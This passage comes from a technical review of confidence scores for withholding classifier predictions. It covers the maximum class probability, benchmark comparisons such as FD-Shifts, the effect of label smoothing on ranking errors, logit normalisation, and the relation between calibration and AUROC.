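However, the theorem requires the classifier's probabilities to be right for each input, or at least to put the inputs in the right order, while calibration only requires them to be right on average among predictions with the same confidence. Suppose that half the predictions with an MCP of 0.80 have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 65% chance. The average is 80%, so the classifier is calibrated at that level. But the MCP cannot distinguish the two halves, and it ranks the weaker half above predictions that have an MCP of 0.75 and are right 75% of the time. A test set can reveal the average, but it usually has only one label for each input, which gives little information about that input's own η. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that the theorem applies.

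The optimality also assumes that all errors cost the same. Franc and colleagues show that when costs differ, the right ranking is by expected cost. Suppose that missing a tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. If a scan has a 5% chance of showing a tumour, the model predicts "benign", with an MCP of 0.95 and an expected cost of 0.5. If a scan has a 60% chance, the model predicts "tumour", with an MCP of 0.60 and an expected cost of 0.4. The MCP ranks the first prediction higher, although the second has the lower expected cost.

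### The FD-Shifts benchmark

How close trained networks come to the ideal is an empirical matter. The most cited evidence is a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which Jaeger and colleagues built to compare scores from research fields that had seldom tested their methods against one another. Besides the MCP, it includes:

- the entropy of the probabilities and the largest logit;
- several scores from MC Dropout, with 50 passes per image, among them the MCP of the averaged probabilities;
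- ConfidNet, which predicts the TCP;
- Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining, and a learned confidence output by DeVries and Taylor;
- the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

The six datasets are SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), ImageNet pictures grouped into broad categories (BREEDS) and tissue slides (CAMELYON). Jaeger and colleagues used convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested them on images from the same source as the training images and on three kinds of shifted images. The first kind had one of fifteen types of corruption, such as blur or noise, at one of five strengths. The second showed subclasses missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar type of ape for a network trained on other apes. The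 third showed entirely new classes, for which every prediction is wrong.

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. The MCP or its dropout-averaged version was the best or nearly the best score on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new images differed from the training images in both context and class, but this advantage largely disappeared when only the class was new. For example, with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest logit had a better AURC than the MCP (0.270 against 0.321) on new classes from Tiny ImageNet, which the benchmark counts as a change of context. On new classes from CIFAR-10, which the benchmark does not count as a change of context, the largest logit was slightly worse (0.318 against 0.312).

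The table gives results for the convolutional networks on ordinary test images. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The last two columns come from Traub and colleagues, who reran the comparison in 2024 with their own metric, AUGRC.

| Test set | AURC, MCP | AURC, dropout-averaged MCP | AURC, ConfidNet | AUGRC, MCP | AUGRC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 48.0 | 82.0 |
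| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 6.86 | 6.89 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 8.13 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 4.93 | 4.70 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 3.44 | 3.43 |

ConfidNet beats the plain MCP on three of the six datasets, and on CAMELYON it halves the AURC. But on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, its AURC is more than twice the MCP's, so the CAMELYON result alone would be a poor reason to choose it there. DeVries and Taylor's confidence output is just as erratic. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest AURC of all the scores on the convolutional network, at 5.22, but on CAMELYON its AURC was 33.8, more than three times the MCP's.

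The dropout-averaged MCP beats the plain MCP in every row, so the benchmark's conclusion is weaker than it may sound if "softmax baseline" means the plain version. The plain MCP also never came first in Traub and colleagues' rankings of thirteen methods on ordinary images. It placed between third, on CIFAR-100, and twelfth, on CIFAR-10, and the methods that beat it varied by dataset. Dropout averaging does not always help, though, and it raised the AURC from 62.5 to 304 for the vision transformer on tissue slides with a sub-class shift.

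Some of these differences come from the classifier rather than the score, because averaging over dropout changes the predictions and often makes them more accurate. Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat dropout averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this for AUROC, but found that dropout averaging had a lower AURC on both datasets because the averaged network made fewer errors.

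### Whether a different metric changes the result

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because a few confident errors can dominate it. Their metric, AUGRC, reordered the leading methods on most datasets but did not change the conclusion about the MCP. Under both metrics, ConfidNet beats the MCP on the same three datasets and loses to it on the same three others. The largest gap is on iWildCam, where ConfidNet's figure is 2.3 times the MCP's with AURC and 1.7 times with AUGRC, so confident errors explain some of the gap but not most of it. Traub and colleagues also report that no score consistently outperforms the MCP across the benchmark, and that dropout averaging improves the MCP in most settings.

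The comparison between ConfidNet and the MCP has another weakness, which neither metric removes. Traub and colleagues used validation data to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On iWildCam and CIFAR-100, they chose dropout for ConfidNet but not for the MCP. The two scores therefore come from different classifiers on these datasets, and a difference in accuracy may explain part of the gap.

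### Scores that round to one

Jaeger and colleagues accidentally found another disadvantage for the MCP. Their experiments produced terabytes of output, and when they tried storing the logits as 16-bit numbers to save space, the MCP's ranking became much worse. They then found that the usual 32-bit numbers also caused errors, especially with the vision transformer.

The cause is the limited precision of numbers close to 1. With two classes, the MCP depends only on the gap Δ between the two logits:

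MCP = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

With a gap of 20 between the two largest logits, the exact maximum class probability (MCP) is about 0.999999998, and the nearest 32-bit number is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, every gap above roughly 17 gives an MCP of exactly 1, so a prediction with a gap of 18 ties with one whose gap is 30. The logits contain the information needed to rank the two predictions, but rounding the softmax output discards it. The same ties occur above a gap of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

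For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 32-bit arithmetic rounded about 82% of the scores to 1. Most of these belonged to correct predictions, since the network was right on 98.76% of the images, but any error that scored 1 tied with all of them. This lowered AUROC to 85.85%, from 94.90% for the same logits in 64-bit arithmetic. Since ties count half, the share of misordered pairs was 14.15% instead of 5.10%, so rounding caused nearly two thirds of it. On BREEDS, rounding lowered AUROC from 94.35% to 88.88%. The convolutional networks produced fewer extreme logits and lost almost no AUROC at 32 bits.

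Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for their benchmark and recommend either doing the same or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. The finding is also a reason to doubt other comparisons that use confident, accurate networks, because a score computed from the raw logits can beat the MCP in 32-bit arithmetic even if the two would rank every prediction identically in exact arithmetic.

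### Medical images and tabular data

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* similarly found that no method consistently outperformed the softmax baseline on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. It compared nine scores, including the baseline, ConfidNet, ensembles, MC Dropout and Trust Score. Every network had the same dropout layers during training, so that if dropout improved the classifier, this would not be mistaken for a better score. The result also held for the methods that the study retested with two other network architectures. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently rank the remaining errors better.

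The baseline score in this study is the probability of the predicted class, which is not always the maximum class probability. For the chest X-rays and retina photographs, the researchers chose a decision threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate, so the network could predict a class with a probability below one half. Under Chow's rule, the predicted class's probability is the right score for a fixed classifier, where the aim is to estimate the chance that the actual prediction is right.

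The baseline's absolute performance in the medical study was less encouraging. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance. But even with a threshold that raised a false alarm on 20% of correct predictions, every score missed a very large share of the errors on most datasets. The well-known alternatives were no more reliable than the baseline, but a method that the study did not test could still be better.

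Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. They divided each method's error rate on accepted predictions by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that classifier. The MCP and the averaged MCP of an ensemble had the lowest mean errors. At 70% coverage on tasks with more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error was 0.117 and the single network's was 0.127, compared with 0.217 and 0.256 for the two worst methods. On two-class tasks, the single network was slightly better than the ensemble, at 0.363 against 0.365.

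Depending on the coverage and the type of task, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The ensemble always had the best average rank, which is evidence for averaging several networks. Added complexity seldom brought a measurable benefit, but the comparison doesn't show that the ordinary MCP is better than most of its rivals.

Pugnana and colleagues also found that, on seven two-class datasets where one class was much rarer, nearly all the methods withheld predictions for a disproportionate share of the rare class, a bias that the overall error rate does not measure. The exceptions were two methods designed to preserve the ranking of the two classes. The bias grew as coverage fell, and at 70% coverage the rare class's share of the accepted predictions was less than half its share of the data for 11 of the 18 methods. Minimising the overall error rate can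 produce this bias even with perfect probabilities, because predictions on a rare class are often the least certain.

### Learning when to withhold

Surprisingly, the two methods most closely connected to Chow's rule performed worst on the tasks with more than two classes. Franc and colleagues designed both to learn the right ranking for any given classifier. The first trains a model to predict the classifier's loss on each input, which estimates 1 − η(x) when all errors are weighted equally. Unlike ConfidNet, it is therefore trained to estimate the right quantity according to the theorem. The second trains a score to minimise a smooth approximation of AURC. Franc and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods recover the right ranking. In their own experiments, with simple linear scores and plentiful data, the second method consistently outperformed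 common baselines.

In Pugnana and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, each method used half of the training data for the classifier and the other half for the score. A weaker classifier may therefore explain part of the poor results. Still, having to split the data is a disadvantage that the MCP avoids.

Another approach trains the classifier and the selection rule together. *SelectiveNet* (2019) adds a selection head, a small output layer that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, to the network that predicts the class. During training, each example's loss is weighted by its selection score, so the network can concentrate on the examples it is likely to accept. A penalty applies if the average score falls below a target coverage. Another head, used only in training, learns to classify every example, which reduces overfitting to the accepted ones. On several image datasets, at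 coverages from 70% to 95%, SelectiveNet had a lower selective risk than an ordinary network that used the MCP as its score.

That comparison changes both the classifier and the score, so it cannot show which produced the gain. In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed keeping the training but ranking the predictions by the resulting network's MCP, as Pugnana and colleagues describe. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet performs better this way across a range of coverages. Apparently, the special training helps the classifier, but the selection head ranks its predictions less well than the MCP does.

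Traub and colleagues' results for Deep Gamblers fit this explanation. They trained networks with the Deep Gamblers loss and ranked the predictions by either the abstention output or the entropy of the class probabilities. The entropy had the lower (better) AUGRC on BREEDS (6.33 against 9.39, in thousandths), CIFAR-100 (55.2 against 64.3), CIFAR-10 (4.09 against 4.40) and SVHN (3.41 against 4.09), and the two tied on CAMELYON. The networks in each pair could have different training settings, but the differences all favor the entropy. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* suggests that this may be because the abstention output tends to overfit when the system must withhold many predictions.

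The same paper also uses the MCP to guide the training of SelectiveNet's selection head, so that the head, which was meant to replace the MCP, matches it more closely. This improved selection over the original SelectiveNet at every coverage, and most at low coverage, where the system accepts only its most confident predictions.

### A recent challenge

The networks in FD-Shifts are now old, and Jaeger and colleagues noted at the time that their convolutional networks were smaller than the best available. More recent work has also produced stronger competing scores. *Know When to Abstain* uses its likelihood-ratio analysis to design two distance-based scores and combines each with a score computed from the logits. The combinations outperformed existing methods on image and language tasks.

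This result is consistent with Chow's theorem, under which the MCP is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probabilities are correct. The combinations keep a logit-based score and add distance information, which suggests that the classifier's own outputs contain much, but not all, of the useful information.

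## The case that training distorts the score and the logits can repair it

Researchers who take the third position say that the MCP ranks errors well for some networks and badly for others, and that training explains much of the difference. In Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet experiments, EfficientNet-V2-XL, a 2021 design, classified 85.6% of the test images correctly, while VGG16, from 2015, classified only 71.6% correctly. The newer network made about half as many errors, but the MCP ranked them far worse, with an AUROC of 77.3% compared with 86.6% for VGG16.

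Neither of the first two positions explains this pair well. The MCP is defined the same way for both networks, so its definition cannot explain the gap between them. Cattelan and Silva raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC by ten points with a simple formula applied to the same logits, so the MCP is far from the best available score for that network.

### The spread across 523 classifiers

The AUROCs that Galil and colleagues measured in 2023, from 0.77 to 0.88, were almost uncorrelated with accuracy across all 523 networks (rank correlation 0.03). Within a family of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but it could be positive or negative. It was 0.84 for one group of vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and −0.70 for the EfficientNet-V2 family, whose more accurate members tended to have lower AUROCs.

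EfficientNet-V2-XL, the classifier from the first section whose accuracy never exceeded 95% however many predictions it withheld, had the lowest AUROC. At low coverage, its error rate rose as coverage fell, so its most confident predictions were wrong more often than those ranked slightly lower. The network with the highest AUROC, the vision transformer ViT-L/16-384, reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about.

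To isolate the effect of training, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed in one training method. The most helpful method was distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities of another network, its teacher. Distillation raised AUROC in almost every pair, even when the teacher ranked errors poorly. In one group of pairs, the student was a pruned copy of its teacher, with some parameters removed, and it still outperformed the teacher. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement, and pretraining on a larger image collection did not help much by itself.

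The vision transformers are the strongest sign that architecture is not the main cause. Those trained with a few particular recipes ranked above every other network in the study, while those trained with other recipes did not stand out. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes' optimisers, pretraining data and image augmentations and found no clear reason for the gap. The only other difference was that the successful recipes used 4,096 images per training step and the others used 2,048 or fewer, which seemed too small a difference to explain it.

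Their comparison lists label smoothing, a common method that softens the training labels, for both successful and unsuccessful recipes, so they had no reason to suspect it. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, dispute the listing for the successful recipes. They searched the papers and published code behind those recipes and found no confirmation that any of them used label smoothing. If none did, label smoothing separates the two groups fairly well. The one unsuccessful recipe listed without it used two other methods that also soften labels.

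### Training methods that lower confidence

Networks usually learn from labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing spreads a small share α of that probability equally over all K classes, so the correct class gets 1 − α + α/K and each other class gets α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Both methods discourage extreme probabilities, and researchers had recommended both to improve calibration.

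Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether such methods also help to detect errors. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each setting, and ranked the predictions by MCP. Besides label smoothing and mixup, they tried three methods:

- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts well;
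- CS-KD, which penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class;
- a penalty on the size of the logits.

The table gives their results for a ResNet110, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. AURC is in thousandths and the other values are percentages.

| Training | AUROC | AURC | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 9.94 | 45.01 |
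| Mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 41.18 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 44.76 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 45.85 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 18.02 | 43.98 |
| Logit penalty | 87.19 | 14.21 | 45.71 |

Label smoothing raised the share of misordered pairs from 9.2% to 18.1%. It also lowered AUROC by six to eight points on the other three networks. Mixup cut the ResNet110's ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but lowered its AUROC by almost four points.

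The last column hardly changes with label smoothing. If correct predictions count as the positives, as in Corbière and colleagues' results, about 45% of the errors score above the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, with or without smoothing. The remaining errors each outscore at most 5% of the correct predictions, so they contribute little to the misordered pairs. An error above the threshold therefore outscored, on average, 14% to 21% of the correct predictions after ordinary training and 34% to 40% after label smoothing. Smoothing moved confident errors further up the ranking, which matters most to a user who acts only on the most confident predictions.

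Better calibration does not by itself worsen the ranking. Focal loss cut ECE to 1.60%, a larger reduction than mixup's, and left AUROC almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues propose a method based on flat minima that improves both calibration and ranking.

The harm was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet110's AUROC fell from 85.00% to 84.03% with mixup and to 82.85% with label smoothing. With mixup, a WideResNet made fewer errors, which improved its AURC slightly, from 52.0 to 50.5 thousandths, but its AUROC fell from 87.75% to 87.47%. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed the same general pattern of harm as the CIFAR networks.

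In Zhu and colleagues' histograms for the ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing spreads the scores of correct predictions down into the range where the errors lie, so the two overlap more. Zhu and colleagues also report that mixup and label smoothing worsened the ECE of the correct predictions taken alone. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy among correct predictions is always 1. Their ECE is therefore one minus their average MCP, and it rises whenever their confidence falls. Lower confidence does not harm the ranking if the errors' scores fall at least as far. The AUROCs show that the errors' scores did not fall that far. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that penalising confidence everywhere erases information about how hard each image is, but this does not explain why confident errors should rise in the ranking relative to correct predictions.

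### Why label smoothing favours errors

Xia and colleagues offer a mechanism for the effect, which they first isolated by training networks from scratch and changing only α. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes. For the paper's final version, in 2025, they retrained the models with new random seeds and data splits.

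Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at or near full coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones. A larger α did more damage. To keep the error rate on accepted predictions within 1%, the smoothed ImageNet networks had to withhold almost all their predictions. Label smoothing also did harm in smaller experiments on film reviews and customer records, though less on the customer records.

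Label smoothing harms the ranking only because networks learn the smoothed targets imperfectly. If the true probability of the predicted class is η, the smoothed target for that class is (1 − α)η + α/K, which rises with η. With ten classes and α = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.82 and 0.55, so their order is preserved. A network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would therefore rank its predictions as well as one that learned the true probabilities.

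Xia and colleagues look for it in the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as a logit rises. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. As before, pₖ is the network's probability for class k and Pₖ is the true one. The gradients for the logit zₖ are

ordinary training: pₖ − Pₖ

label smoothing: pₖ − [(1 − α)Pₖ + α/K]

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra push that comes from smoothing:

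α(Pₖ − 1/K)

A positive value pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, Pₖ is the correctness probability η(x), so the push on the largest logit is α(η(x) − 1/K). It is strongest for the predictions most likely to be right. Suppose two images have the same MCP, but one prediction has a 90% chance of being right and the other 50%. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.08 on the first and 0.04 on the second, so the prediction more likely to be right loses more confidence.

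The same happens with the actual labels of individual training images. When the network is right, smoothing pushes its largest logit down by α(1 − 1/K), or 0.09 in this example. When the network is wrong, smoothing pushes its largest logit up by α/K, or 0.01, and pushes the true class's logit down by 0.09, which widens the wrong class's lead.

The formula compares the two losses for the same outputs at a single step. Over a training run the two networks diverge, so the formula cannot predict how much smoothing will lower AUROC, and Xia and colleagues call their account a potential explanation. In one of two tests, they compared predictions with similar MCPs on new images. In the smoothed networks, errors had larger top logits than correct predictions, as the formula suggests, whereas in the ordinary ResNet-50 the two groups had similar top logits.

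The other test added about 51,000 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 photographs. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they should fit the sketches less well, and smoothing should leave them too confident in their wrong answers on sketches. At 10% coverage, the ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 94 errors on photographs and 74 on sketches. The ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.3 accepted 258 on photographs and 647 on sketches. The vision transformer showed a similar but smaller increase.

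Training with a negative α might reverse the effect, but the target for the correct class would then exceed 1. No softmax output can reach that target, so the training loss has no minimum. Xia and colleagues could not get runs stable enough to test the idea.

Distillation, like label smoothing, trains a network on soft labels, but Galil and colleagues found that it improves the ranking. A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities differ from image to image, so they can carry information about which images are hard, whereas label smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

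### Normalising the logits

Retraining a large network is expensive, and many users only have the finished model. Cattelan and Silva therefore looked for a better score that needs only the logits. Their best method has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the logits from each logit.
2. Divide the results by their p-norm, a measure of their overall size.
3. Take the largest of the resulting numbers as the confidence score.

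With μ for the mean of the logits, the score is

maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The predicted class stays the same, because the first two steps preserve the order of the logits within an image. The number p controls how much the smaller logits count. Cattelan and Silva try whole numbers up to ten and keep the one with the lowest AURC on labelled images not used in training. The best value was usually between 4 and 6. If no value gives a lower AURC than the MCP, they keep the MCP.

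An example with 1,000 classes shows how this can change the ranking. For image A, the two largest logits are 10 and 8, and the other 998 are 0. For image B, the largest logit is 8.62 and the other 999 are 0. Both images have an MCP of about 0.85. Most of A's remaining probability belongs to a single class, which has 0.11, while B's is spread evenly over 999 classes, at about 0.00015 each. With p = 5, the normalised score is 0.945 for A and 1 for B, because A's second logit adds to the sum of fifth powers used to normalise the score, and logits of 0 add nothing.

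If the probabilities were right, both predictions would have an 85% chance of being correct, and preferring B would be a mistake. The new score helps only if the network gives too much probability to classes that have no real chance of being correct. This happens in EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL, where the classes ranked 100th and lower together added twice as much to the softmax sum as the runner-up did. In the normalised score, they added about 2% as much as the runner-up.

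The repaired score can be computed from the full list of class probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes, and subtracting the mean over classes removes that constant. The score recovers information that the MCP drops by keeping only the largest probability.

Cattelan and Silva tested the method on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images to choose p and 45,000 to evaluate the method, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the NAURC for some of the classifiers, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

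| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | NAURC, MCP | NAURC, normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.223 | no gain |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 0.184 | no gain |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 73.5 | 0.183 | no gain |
| MnasNet 1.3 | 76.5 | 0.327 | 0.183 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 0.322 | 0.168 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1 | 0.301 | 0.162 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6 | 0.440 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1 | 0.147 | no gain |

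The repair cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by 62%. Before the repair, no threshold could bring that network's error rate down to 2%. Afterwards, the network could accept 55% of the images at that rate. The two MnasNets, small networks designed for phones, differ mainly in width, yet one badly needed the repair and the other didn't need it at all. Architecture seems unlikely to explain that difference.

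Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved by more than 0.01. That share is weak evidence about networks in general, because most of the 84 come from a single software library, and Cattelan and Silva added others partly because Galil and colleagues had singled them out. For the remaining 26, the MCP was already as good as anything Cattelan and Silva tried. Using the new score on VGG16 would have worsened its NAURC from 0.184 to 0.202, so the method has to include a comparison with the MCP on labelled images. Fewer than 500 of these images were enough for near-optimal results on ImageNet.

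Much of the gain does not depend on the p-norm. The gap between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC to 0.194, about nine tenths of the full improvement. A well-chosen temperature does almost as well. But the largest logit without normalisation gave 0.768, much worse than the MCP. The successful scores all reduce the influence of the many small logits, and they tend to help the same networks.

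Once every classifier used its better score, accuracy almost completely determined the order of their AURCs, so a user who can apply the repair has little reason to choose a less accurate network for its better ranking.

The rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found probably doesn't explain these gains, because it affects very confident networks and the repair mostly helps less confident ones. Xia and colleagues also used 64-bit numbers and still found that normalisation brought their smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones. Normalisation made little difference to the ordinary networks, as expected if it undoes a distortion they don't have. It doesn't always work, and in one street scene a large block of wrong pixels kept its high confidence.

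### Underconfidence as the warning sign

Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers that gave many images an MCP above 0.999 mostly ranked their errors well and gained little from dividing the logits by their size, while those with more moderate MCPs tended to rank poorly and gain a lot. They had expected the opposite, because earlier work had attributed overconfidence to logits that keep growing during training, and they thought the division would lower the scores of overconfident errors. EfficientNet-V2-XL was underconfident, with accuracy higher than its average confidence. Cattelan and Silva suspected that label smoothing and mixup were the cause.

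Underconfidence alone does not spoil the ranking. Xia and colleagues point out that raising every correct probability to the power of 1,000 would make a classifier extremely underconfident but leave its ranking perfect. They consider Cattelan and Silva's account of poor ranking incomplete because it does not explain how the network treats errors and correct predictions differently. In their own account, label smoothing causes both the low average MCP and the poor ranking. It lowers confidence overall, which makes the network underconfident on average, but it lowers the confidence of likely errors less, which makes them harder to separate from correct predictions.

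The same account explains why normalisation works on networks trained with label smoothing. Their errors tend to have a larger top logit than correct predictions with the same MCP, and normalisation lowers the score when the top logit is larger. In the example, image A has a larger top logit and a lower normalised score than image B. In networks trained without label smoothing, the size of the top logit gives little extra information about errors, so there is little to correct.

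The evidence for label smoothing as a cause is strong, since Xia and colleagues changed nothing else between training runs. It is less certain how much of the variation among public networks label smoothing explains. Xia and colleagues inspected training code and found that many of the poorly ranking families, including EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt, used it. But they did not check every model, and those training recipes often include mixup and other methods. They left mixup out of their experiments, so the gradient argument does not yet cover it.

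### New and corrupted images

Cattelan and Silva chose p on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested whether it still worked on two other datasets. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Classifiers that gained from normalisation on the original images gained by similar amounts on ImageNetV2. They all ranked errors worse there than on the original images, but by about as much as their lower accuracy would predict.

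For a ResNet-50, they measured coverage, the share of predictions the system could accept while keeping the network's original accuracy of 80.8%. On ImageNetV2, where overall accuracy fell to 69.8%, coverage was 76.2% with the MCP and 78.7% with normalised logits. At the second level of corruption, where accuracy fell to 58.9%, coverage was 52.3% with the MCP and 58.6% with normalised logits.

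## Why a calibrated score can still rank errors badly

Training with mixup made one network better calibrated but worse at ranking its errors. A model can even have one of these properties without the other, as Galil and colleagues show with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every prediction gets the same score. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, because predictions at 0.6 are always right and predictions at 0.4 are always wrong. But its AUROC is 1, and an investor who acts only on predictions with a score of 0.6 never acts on a wrong one.

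Several common measures, including ECE and AURC, do not reflect model B's better ranking. AURC is 0.05 for model A and about 0.23 for model B, because any coverage above 40% includes some of model B's many errors. NAURC, which corrects for accuracy, is a perfect 0 for model B and 1 for model A.

A score can also lose its calibration while its ranking stays the same. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* simulates 10,000 predictions whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model's scores equal those chances. Another model makes the same predictions, but its scores are 0.9 plus a tenth of the chance, so they all lie between 0.9 and 1. The first model has an ECE of 0.02 and the second 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 because their scores put the predictions in the same order.

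Converting model B's scores from 0.6 to 1 and from 0.4 to 0 would calibrate the model. Model A gives every prediction the same score, so no such conversion can improve its ranking.

### Why calibration requires overlap

Suppose that S is a calibrated confidence score with density f(s), the height of its histogram at score s. Of the predictions with score s, a fraction s is right and a fraction 1 − s is wrong. The accuracy a is then the average score. Separate histograms for the two groups, each with a total area of 1, have these heights:

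correct predictions: s f(s) / a

errors: (1 − s) f(s) / (1 − a)

Both heights are positive at every score strictly between 0 and 1 that the classifier uses, so every such score occurs in both groups.

A calibrated score can avoid any overlap between the scores of errors and correct predictions only if it is always 0 or 1. With K classes, the MCP is at least 1/K, so it can never be 0, and a calibrated MCP has overlap whenever the classifier makes any errors. In this sense, Corbière and colleagues were right that the overlap is there by design. But the best possible score, η(x), is also calibrated, so it usually has overlap too.

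For a calibrated score, the histograms of errors and correct predictions cross where the score equals the accuracy. The error histogram is higher below that point and lower above it. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) describes the same kind of crossing for the predicted risks of patients and healthy people.

### How the spread of the scores fixes AUROC

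For a calibrated score, AUROC follows from the accuracy and the spread of the scores. Take two predictions with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The difference is 0.30, exactly the gap between the two scores. This holds for any two calibrated scores s and s′, because

s(1 − s′) − s′(1 − s) = s − s′

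Averaged over all pairs of predictions, the chance of a correctly ordered pair minus the chance of a wrongly ordered one is therefore E|S − S′|, the average gap between the scores of two predictions drawn independently. Pairs with one correct prediction and one error make up a share 2a(1 − a) of all pairs. Dividing by that share gives AUROC minus (1 − AUROC), so

AUROC = 1/2 + E|S − S′| / (4a(1 − a))

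If the score is calibrated, its distribution also determines the risk-coverage curve, because the selective risk at any coverage is 1 minus the average score of the accepted predictions. Both results can therefore be computed from the scores without labels. The table gives worked examples for some calibrated scores.

| Calibrated scores | Accuracy | Average gap | AUROC | Selective risk at half coverage |
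|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 (model A) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Half at 0.84, half at 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 12.5% |
| Half at 0.99, half at 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 25% |

The second and fourth rows have the same average gap, but the fourth has a higher AUROC because its accuracy is 0.90, which makes pairs of a correct prediction and an error rarer. The fourth row also shows that a modest AUROC can be useful. Its AUROC of 0.75 is lower than that of every ImageNet classifier in Galil and colleagues' study, yet withholding the lower-scoring half of the predictions cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% among the rest. The last row describes the simulated medical example, where the formula gives an AUROC of 0.83 and the simulation gave 0.82.

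The MCP cannot fall below 1/K for K classes, which limits its spread and, if the classifier is calibrated, its AUROC. For a calibrated two-class classifier with 95% accuracy, the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.974. It reaches that value only if a tenth of the classifier's predictions have an MCP of 0.5 and the rest have an MCP of 1.

The formula for AUROC follows from a published result in insurance mathematics. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, compares two measures that are both called the Gini index. Economists use one of them to measure inequality, and it equals the average gap between two random incomes divided by twice the mean income. The other measures ranking and equals 2 × AUROC − 1, a conversion that *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives for credit scoring. Wüthrich proves that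 for a calibrated score, the ranking index is the economists' index of the scores divided by a constant. When the outcome is right or wrong, that constant is 1 − a, which gives

2 × AUROC − 1 = E|S − S′| / (2a(1 − a))

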